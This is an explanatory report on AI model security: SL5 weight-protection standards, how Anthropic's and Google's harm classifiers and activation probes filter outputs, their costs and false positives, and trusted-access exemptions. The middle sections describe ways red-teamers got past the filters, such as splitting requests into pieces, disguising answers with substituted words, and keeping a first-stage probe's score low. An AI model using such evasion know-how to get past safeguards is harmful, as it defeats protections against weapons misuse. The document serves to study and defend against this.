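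Newer models also weaken the argument for leaving state attackers out of scope. Anthropic now believes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet the August report still excluded targeted state attacks. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and in its log it describes the safeguards for such models as going beyond ASL-3. Anthropic has since rewritten its thresholds and places Mythos 5 below the higher one, so it hasn't broken a rule. But the original case for excluding states no longer holds for its strongest models, and the remaining reason is that states are hard to defend against.

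### What SL5 would demand

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary standard for SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft, written for the SL5 Task Force, supplements an existing American government catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what it would have to add.

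All work on the protected models would take place on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit on that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Data too large to send at that speed would have to travel on encrypted disks. Code would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run inside an enclave, and nobody could write and run programs there interactively.

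The buildings would follow rules the American government uses for rooms holding intelligence secrets. They would have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding would stop the computers' radio emissions from revealing data. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times and escort everybody else. The company would vet these people again every 13 months and restrict what they could do after leaving the company.

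The draft also calls for chips that can block the host computer's access to their memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because their memory protection depends on a secure area in the host's processor, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. Designers have to build in such features before manufacture, so laboratories would need to negotiate with chip makers years ahead.

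These defences would slow work down, though it is hard to say by how much. A researcher who studies a model's inner workings might change her code dozens of times a day, and in an enclave each version would need to be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the sites could not exchange data over the network fast enough. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites could synchronise once a day by carrying disks between them.

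In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that strict government-style division of information would impose "prohibitive productivity costs", that American security clearances take too long, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The draft tries to avoid some of these problems. It would let staff work from specially built offices in cities such as San Francisco, let AI-generated experiments run in confined machines outside the enclaves without full human review, and have companies do their own vetting.

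A company that protected only its weights could also avoid some of the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top security levels to disrupt daily work more when a company protects research ideas than when it protects weights. The SL5 draft accordingly lets a company choose a lighter set of building rules if it is worried about stolen weights and keys but not about sabotage or stolen ideas.

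The commercial cost could be even larger. The public can't reach any part of the protected network, so a company couldn't sell access to a model on it as it does now. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a laboratory could keep running models for users at SL5. The draft's main use case is a laboratory that earns more from using its model to automate research than from selling access to it. Such a laboratory would close both routes to public misuse, but only by giving up the service that the output filter is meant to make safe.

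Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can find a state's recruits without government help, and whether encrypted links between buildings can withstand a state. They haven't set the actual limit on outgoing data. They also question the value of the draft's building certificates, which would come from a company's own security chief. These doubts concern some of the most important parts of the plan, so a company could meet every requirement in the draft and still not know whether it had reached SL5.

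Attackers are also improving. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach that level and expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have fewer resources than states. If AI lets a criminal gang do what once took an intelligence agency, a company that keeps the same controls will fall to a lower level on RAND's scale. In August, Anthropic gave two more reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites, some with less mature security, and each improvement in its customer checks makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

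### What developers are obliged to do

Developers commit to security levels largely through their own policies, which they can change. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions listed required controls for each standard. The company found these lists too rigid and dropped them, though it kept the ASL-3 label and the broad aims. It promised published roadmaps with safety goals and regular risk reports instead. These give outsiders more information about present security but fewer fixed requirements to hold the company to.

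Version 3.0 also contains recommendations for the whole industry. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they cite RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic was recommending more than it had achieved, since its risk report of the same month still excluded sophisticated insiders.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its security chapter asks each signatory to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders without state backing. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, but a signatory would find it hard to justify excluding everyone with access to the weights.

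California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. NIST, the American standards agency, is preparing more technical guidance. Its sets of security controls for AI systems mention model weights by name.

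California's law makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer decide how much to promise. A developer could still narrow its protections against insiders shortly before a launch, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but it would now have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

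## How does an output filter decide what to block?

An output filter has to keep customers of the hosted model from getting help with a weapon. It decides what to block using classifiers, which are models that score how harmful a text is.

### Why refusal training needs help

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report that training a model to refuse jailbreaks that had already succeeded didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

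Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that making the model itself stricter can damage its other abilities, complicates training that is already complex, and leaves the developer less able to patch a weakness later. Researchers have instead tried training models to forget dangerous knowledge, but some of it often remains. Developers can also keep dangerous texts out of the training data, but this is hard to adjust when a new threat appears.

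A separate classifier avoids most of these problems because the developer can retrain it without changing the model that customers use. An attacker also has to write a single prompt that both gets the model to answer and keeps the classifier from detecting the misuse. Refusal training still prevents some misuse, and developers keep improving it. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, with no increase in needless refusals.

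Developers restrict these classifiers to a few subjects because every filter blocks some legitimate requests, and each added filter can block more. Ten filters that each wrongly blocked 0.05% of traffic could together block as much as 0.5%. These errors are easier to justify in a filter for weapons that could kill thousands of people than in one for ordinary crime.

A narrow subject is also easier to define. Sharma and colleagues built a filter for chemical weapons whose list of *harmless* subjects includes making a gun, writing a computer virus and planning an assassination. They leave these crimes to other safeguards so that the classifier can learn one subject well. They got better results when they built the classifier from a model with only its basic training than from one that had also been trained to refuse. They suspect that refusal training gives a model a broad sense of harm that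 includes any talk of explosives, which makes a precise definition harder to learn.

### Writing down what is forbidden

Anthropic starts with a document it calls a constitution, which lists in ordinary language what the filter should block and allow. Anthropic's summary of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

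The forbidden list for the chemical-weapons filter covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the category that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. It also covers evading supplier and customs checks. The permitted list includes school chemistry, household cleaning products, wastewater treatment and the chemistry of fireworks. It even includes "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons, which fits Anthropic's view that the danger comes from detailed help over a long project.

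Every training example is labeled either harmful or harmless, with no separate list of borderline uses, so the classifier learns the boundary from examples on either side of it. Borderline requests tend to get middling scores, and the developer sets a threshold that determines whether they are blocked. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongly blocked conversations under fixed limits.

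Because of this procedure, the permitted list affects security as well as convenience. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, which lets more attacks through. When the researchers added training examples based on the permitted list, the filter's robustness rose by more than 40%. They could also reduce wrongful blocks by checking which harmless subjects an earlier version had blocked, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

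### Turning the lists into examples

A classifier needs thousands of examples, and no developer has thousands of real conversations with people building chemical weapons, so Anthropic has language models write the examples. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes questions for each category on the two lists, then writes both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals, because refusals labelled as harmful would train the classifier to treat them as harmful.

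Next, the developers create more examples by translating and rephrasing the ones they have, changing the instructions around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. This helps the classifier recognise a forbidden subject when it is disguised. A language model can also generate new attacks for the training set, including long ones that span several turns. Sharma and colleagues add harmless conversations collected from contractors to show the classifier what ordinary use looks like. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of the data with about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful.

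Training on more examples and more kinds of disguise generally improved the classifiers, but poor examples could make them worse. The researchers left machine-invented attacks out of the chemical-weapons training set because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories.

With written lists and synthetic data, a developer can respond quickly to a new threat by adding a category and generating examples, without waiting for real cases. But the examples cover only disguises that a person has thought of or a model has generated. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect attackers to find new weaknesses, and they recommend watching for new attacks and using other defences alongside the classifiers.

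### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The 2025 filter has two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. The input classifier is a language model that receives the prompt inside a set of instructions and completes a sentence about whether the prompt was harmful. The instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language, whatever the hidden message, and any text too garbled for anyone to tell what it is about. An innocent puzzle can therefore trigger the filter, but the developer doesn't have to decode every cipher to block the dangerous ones.

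The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots display their answers as they write them. If the filter waited for the complete answer, either the user would already have read it or the company would have to hold back every answer until it was finished. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the output classifier to score the answer after each token (a word or piece of a word). The score estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, given what the model has written so far. If the score crosses the threshold, the filter stops the answer at that token.

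Once the filter has stopped an answer, a later drop in the score can't restore it. The score that matters is therefore the highest one so far. But if developers train the classifier only on its highest score, it learns from a single token in each example, which makes training unstable. Sharma and colleagues began by training on every token's score and gradually shifted to the highest one. At token t, the probability used in training was

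p = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · (highest σ(z) up to token t)

where z is the classifier's raw score, σ converts it into a probability, and ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

This kind of filter can still stop an answer too late. The researchers cut off about 10,000 answers to attacks at the point where the filter would have stopped them, and a language model judged the text before that point harmful in 1.17% of the attempts.

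These two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Almost all of the added cost came from reading prompts. In the traffic sample used for the estimate, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607, so the input classifier had about 32 times as much text to read.

### Why the question and answer belong together

Splitting the work between two classifiers left a gap, because neither saw the whole exchange. In further tests, Anthropic's red-teamers (people it authorises to attack the filter) found ways to break a forbidden request into pieces that looked innocent on their own. They also got the model to disguise its answers, such as by using harmless words in place of sensitive ones. A person who had read the question would understand such an answer, but the output classifier hadn't seen the question.

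Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens, as the model writes. This makes it much easier to spot a substitution that makes sense only in light of the prompt. A request split into pieces also becomes easier to recognise once the model starts to put the pieces together in its answer.

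Because the classifier reads the input and the answer together, an attacker needs a disguise that works on the whole conversation. In red-teaming, serious bypasses turned up less than half as often per query as with the two older classifiers. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too.

An attacker can influence an output classifier that never reads the prompt only through the model's answer. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, so the attacker can try to influence it directly. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could run both kinds for extra protection, but they chose the simpler design.

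The filter also used 50% more compute, because the exchange classifier that now read every answer was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than Anthropic's older output classifier.

### Reading the model's own activations

To cut the cost, the researchers made use of work that the protected model does anyway. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally has no further need of them. A linear probe is a very cheap classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

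p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total. To compute Wᵀψ, the probe multiplies the two lists item by item and sums the products. The total, Wᵀψ + b, is called the logit and written z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 3 gives 95%, and a logit of −3 gives 5%.

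The probe for Claude reads the activations of every layer, because versions that read fewer layers caught fewer attacks. It still needs very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe performs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe this simple sometimes gives a single token a very high score for no good reason. Since one flag can end an answer, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores during training by averaging the logits over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −2. Alone, the high score would mean a probability above 99.9%. The average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which means a probability of 20%. A passage that describes something dangerous should score highly on many tokens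 in a row, so averaging should lower its score only slightly.

The researchers tried several window lengths and found that about 16 tokens worked best. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the computer stores only one number instead of the last 16.

**Weighting the suspicious tokens.** The probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. The opening is then labelled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training pushes the probe's score for it towards 50%.

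Cunningham and colleagues solve this with the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They calculate the error at each token and give it the weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit at token t, the sum runs over all the tokens that the probe scores, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. The researchers set τ to 1. The tokens that the probe finds most suspicious then account for nearly all of the loss.

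For example, if the probe gives an exchange smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, the third point gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.06, because the third point scored high and the low scores on the harmless opening barely count. A plain average of the three losses would be 2.70, almost all of it from those low scores.

If the exchange is harmless, the same logits give a weighted loss of 3.04, compared with a plain average of 1.03, so training penalizes the one confident false alarm about three times as heavily. This suits a filter that runs while the model is answering, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a legitimate user. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked better than either alone or the highest-score method that Sharma and colleagues had used for the same problem.

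### Combining the probe with a larger classifier

Anthropic's production filter runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the filter sends the exchange to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Adding logits gives a very confident score more influence than averaging probabilities does. Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −4 (2%). The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give 49%.

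The combination works because the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, their scores agreed less with each other than the scores of two ordinary classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers tuned the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on that tuning.

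If an attack keeps the probe's score low, the larger classifier can't correct the mistake because the filter never sends it the exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised this problem in their earlier study, pointing out that even a slightly weaker first stage could help an attacker a great deal. The remedy is to set a low threshold for sending exchanges to the larger classifier, which is practical because the user notices at most a short delay.

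It is less clear whether a probe is harder to fool than an ordinary classifier. Anthropic says an attacker can trick a model into a bad answer much more easily than he can manipulate its internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues thought probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model the attacker is manipulating. Their test used attacks aimed at other filters. Red-teamers have since attacked the production filter directly, and it held up better than Anthropic's earlier designs, but they were testing the probe and the larger classifier together.

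A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried a related method that copies the protected model's last layer and retrains the copy as a classifier, while the rest of the model runs as normal. The retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the protected model. A probe with a running average did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model. The probe was still the better first stage where the filter had to use very little compute.

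### What a cascade costs

Engineers call an arrangement like this a cascade. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂

Before they added probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two ordinary classifiers. The first stage was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average. The first stage accounts for 77% of this. The developer therefore gains little by passing on less traffic, because the cascade would still use 0.33 units per exchange even if the first stage passed on nothing.

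A probe removes most of that fixed cost. Its own cost is close to zero, and in a month of trial use on customers' conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. The formula gives roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. This agrees with the eightfold saving that the researchers report. They express the cost of each of their four filters as a percentage of the oldest one's cost:

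| Filter | Cost relative to the oldest filter |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% |
| Probe, followed by probe and classifier combined | 3.5% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the improvement. Compute falls by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, but a cascade that uses 0.43 times as much compute explains a factor of only 2.3. Much of the rest came from a newer classifier and more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes alone cut compute by a factor of three. The two factors multiply to about 7 instead of 5.4, so the published figures can only be approximate.

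The percentages in the table compare filters with one another, so the 3.5% in the last row is not the extra compute the filter adds to running the model. Anthropic estimates that the newest filter would add roughly 1% if applied to traffic for Claude Opus 4.0. Taking 3.5% of the 23.7% increase that Sharma and colleagues reported gives a similar figure, 0.8%, but this is only a rough check because the two studies used different classifiers and protected different models. The same classifier also adds a smaller percentage when the model it protects takes more compute to run.

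A filter's cost affects safety as well as profit. A company has a reason to use a filter on only a few models if it adds 25% to the cost of every answer, but cost is a poor excuse for leaving a dangerous model unfiltered if the filter adds only 1%.

### How OpenAI and Google divide the work

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a subject rather than an attack. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's documents, a fast classifier checks whether an exchange is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor that uses more compute examines it.

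Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intentions. An attacker who presents a dangerous biology question as ordinary coursework might get a low score from a probe trained to detect harm, but OpenAI's filter should still send the question to the monitor because it is about biology. The attacker would have to hide the subject itself to avoid the monitor.

The drawback is that the monitor also receives every biology student's homework, so f in the cost formula can't fall much below the subject's share of all traffic. That is tolerable for biology but would be much less tolerable for cyberattacks, because programming is a main use of these models and much ordinary code resembles security work.

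In a Google study, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model. They say their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A common type of probe averages its scores over the whole text, so it can miss a short harmful passage. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens score 6 and all the others score −2. The average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which looks suspicious, but −1.96 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which looks harmless.

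Training on long prompts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised the cost of training more than tenfold. They instead redesigned the probe so that it could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One design, called MultiMax, adds up the highest score that each of several scorers finds anywhere in the text, so harmless text can't dilute the result. Another averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Like Anthropic's smoothing, this reduces the effect of a single token with an unusually high score. The researchers found that the probe also needed varied training data to handle conversations of several turns.

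Google's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the researchers warn that the margins of uncertainty are wide. A wrongly flagged prompt carries more weight in this measure than a missed attack.

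The upper threshold saves money because the filter blocks obvious attacks without running the language model. It also means that the probe can block a legitimate user by itself if its score is high enough. In Anthropic's design, the larger classifier always checks an exchange before the filter blocks it. Google's language model follows written instructions and has no special training as a classifier. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other sets of instructions and found none clearly better, whereas Sharma and colleagues got better results from smaller models they had trained for the task.

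The Google probes in this study read only the prompt. They can stop a request before the model writes anything, but would miss harm that becomes clear only in the answer. Kramár and colleagues list probes for the model's answers as important future work. They also say their methods do little against attackers who keep adjusting a prompt until it gets through.

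## What do filters cost legitimate users, and who gets exemptions?

A filter that stops attackers also stops some legitimate users. Developers usually report this effect as a flag rate, the share of ordinary traffic that the filter blocks. The published rates are easy to misread because they measure different things.

### What the published rates count

The research filter that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 raised Claude's refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more refusals per thousand requests.

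Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, in a shadow deployment, where it scored customers' conversations without blocking any. At face value, it interferes with use about an eighth as often as the older filter. The comparison is loose, though, because the two filters protected different models and ran on different traffic.

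The figure is much higher for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said the safeguards trigger a "fallback" in under 5% of sessions. In a fallback, an older and less capable model answers the request.

That rate is up to a hundred times as high as 0.05%, partly because a single flag is enough to count a whole session. If a session has 20 exchanges and each has the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of exchanges. With 50 exchanges per session, the figure is about 0.1%. Fable's filters also cover far more topics, including biology and hacking in general as well as weapons.

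All of these figures are averages over every user, and most people never ask a model about viruses, so a company can truthfully report a tiny flag rate even if some professions find its model very hard to use. For example, if one exchange in 200 concerns professional biology and all the flags fall on those exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks one in ten of the biologists' requests.

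### Why most flags are false

Almost everyone who asks a model about biology has an innocent reason, so even an accurate filter blocks far more innocent people than attackers. As an illustration, if one exchange in ten million were harmful, a filter that flags 0.05% of exchanges would block about 5,000 of those ten million, and at most one of the 5,000 would be harmful.

A flag still raises the chance that an exchange is harmful 2,000-fold, from one in ten million to one in 5,000, but that is far too low to justify accusing anyone. The result also depends on the assumed prevalence of harmful exchanges, which outsiders have no good way to estimate. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, up to 100 of the same 5,000 blocked exchanges would be harmful, or one for every 49 innocent ones.

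Whether 5,000 blocks are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Most blocks probably lose the user a little time or leave them with a weaker answer, while the attack the filter is meant to prevent could kill thousands of people. But stopping one harmful exchange is worth much less than stopping one attack. Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

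That repetition helps the developer because the filter gets dozens of chances to catch the same person. But a virologist also asks dozens of similar questions, so repeated flags on one account are weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if false alarms were independent.

### A filter that blocked nearly all biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost every biology question. Its guide for developers called the safeguards "deliberately conservative". A broad classifier is quicker to build than a precise one, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The earlier release helped other users at the expense of people with biology questions.

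Precise filtering is hard in biology because dangerous and useful work can look the same. In one example from Anthropic, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. In another, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update helped patients, students and doctors much more than laboratory scientists. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug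 development.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Such a change can reduce false positives without making the filter any better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect "high fallback rates" to an older model, even on routine cybersecurity tasks. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger them. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the older model. A user who switches back may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation.

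A biologist may have to pay for a request to Fable even if a filter blocks it before the model has written anything. Anthropic charges for these blocked biology requests because free attempts would make it cheaper to probe the filter. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. The company says it charges only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, so its cyber filters evidently block harmless requests more often.

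Telling users about a filter can also increase over-blocking. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards on work to develop frontier AI models, then made them visible after complaints. It warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. But when a filter is hidden, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model or the filter caused it.

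### What blocked users report

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash among AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. The backlash was awkward for Anthropic, which was promoting the model for drug discovery.

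Programmers had similar problems. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, developers who work in C, C++ and Rust appear to be among the worst affected. Files containing ordinary programming terms such as "unsafe" or "hook" could trigger a block. In some cases, even a search for unused lines of code caused Fable 5 to switch to the older model.

The problem predates Fable 5. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a developer's account of a case from April 2026. The developer asked Anthropic's coding tool about new settings for hooks in git, a program that records changes to code. Hooks run a script when something happens in a project. The tool replied that the request appeared to break Anthropic's usage policy, and suggested applying for an exemption or switching to an older model.

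These stories suggest that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless tasks because of the words they contained. We can't tell from the stories how often this happened, because people rarely post about requests that went through. The developers' figures don't resolve this either, because they average over all users. But the developers concede that safeguards can hinder legitimate work, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

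Benchmark scores are another way to measure how much filters reduce a model's usefulness, because Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are identical apart from their safeguards. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, cites Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work on a computer. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the public version with stricter filters, scored 55.8%, so the stricter filters lowered the score by about a twelfth.

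The loss varies widely by subject. On a test of scientific research tasks, the newer Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For protein design and two cybersecurity tests, the company gives only Mythos 5.2's score, because Fable's safeguards intervene on those tests. Anthropic ran or selected these comparisons itself, but they fit the complaints fairly well, with a small loss across broad technical work and a severe one in a few professions.

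### What an exemption changes

To help researchers blocked by filters, developers offer trusted access, a version of the model with fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. They can then exempt a hospital laboratory, for example, while keeping strict filters for users they haven't checked.

Anthropic already offered exemptions from its filters when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. They were for organisations it had an established relationship with, and staff first checked that each one was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the company's rules in the past. The exemptions covered only particular classifiers, and monitoring continued. Anthropic could turn the filters back on if it saw misuse or work outside the agreed scope.

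Exemptions might also attract thieves. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, the codes that let a program use a model, especially keys belonging to exempt organisations. In 2025 it judged that an attacker was unlikely to exploit an exemption. That judgement looks somewhat optimistic after the breach of Claude Mythos Preview a year later, in which outsiders used a key obtained through contractors.

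Anthropic first gave access to its most capable models, the Mythos models, to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Forrester reports that Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, the American government and approved biology researchers. Anthropic has since let security teams and life scientists apply for access to Mythos models through separate verification programmes.

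OpenAI started with a more open process for cybersecurity. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for users who provided more evidence that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks on systems.

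The table compares the companies' main application-based programmes, using Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's Daybreak overview and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks | What users gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, description of the work; organisations also attest to account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities |
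| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional testing work, background checks and tighter security | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also a detailed review with the American government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra |
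| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
| Trusted Access for Biology (OpenAI) | Organisations | Affiliation, research purpose, controls against insiders | Use of general models for approved biology research |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat independent security researchers differently. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Blue tier leaves the standard filters on for Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company publishes how many more requests an approved user gets through, so it is hard to say which tier helps more in practice.

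No tier removes every filter. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester still faces the full biology filter. The company also prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. In an approval letter, Anthropic (2026) says it will continue to block ransomware development, whatever the user's status. The letter gives approved users a form for reporting permitted work that the filter has blocked.

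Both companies also try to keep exemptions from spreading beyond approved users. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an approved user or administrator enables it, and forbids customers from building it into products for outsiders. Anthropic will let a security firm use Claude for clients with separate approval, if the firm's staff review the finished work and clients never prompt the model themselves. Without such rules, one approved company could give thousands of unvetted people access to the restricted model.

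A developer can withdraw this access quickly. Anthropic may narrow or end it at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI requires biology customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and may suspend them without a refund at its sole discretion. This power to suspend is useful if somebody has stolen a laboratory's login, but it leaves an honest laboratory with little protection if OpenAI suspends it by mistake halfway through a project.

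### Watching accounts after the answer

A developer that banned everyone its filter flagged would ban thousands of innocent people for each attacker. It can judge users more accurately by reviewing conversations afterwards. Anthropic's offline monitors use more powerful classifiers than its live filter because they don't delay responses to users. They look for jailbreaks that the live filter missed and help the company measure false alarms.

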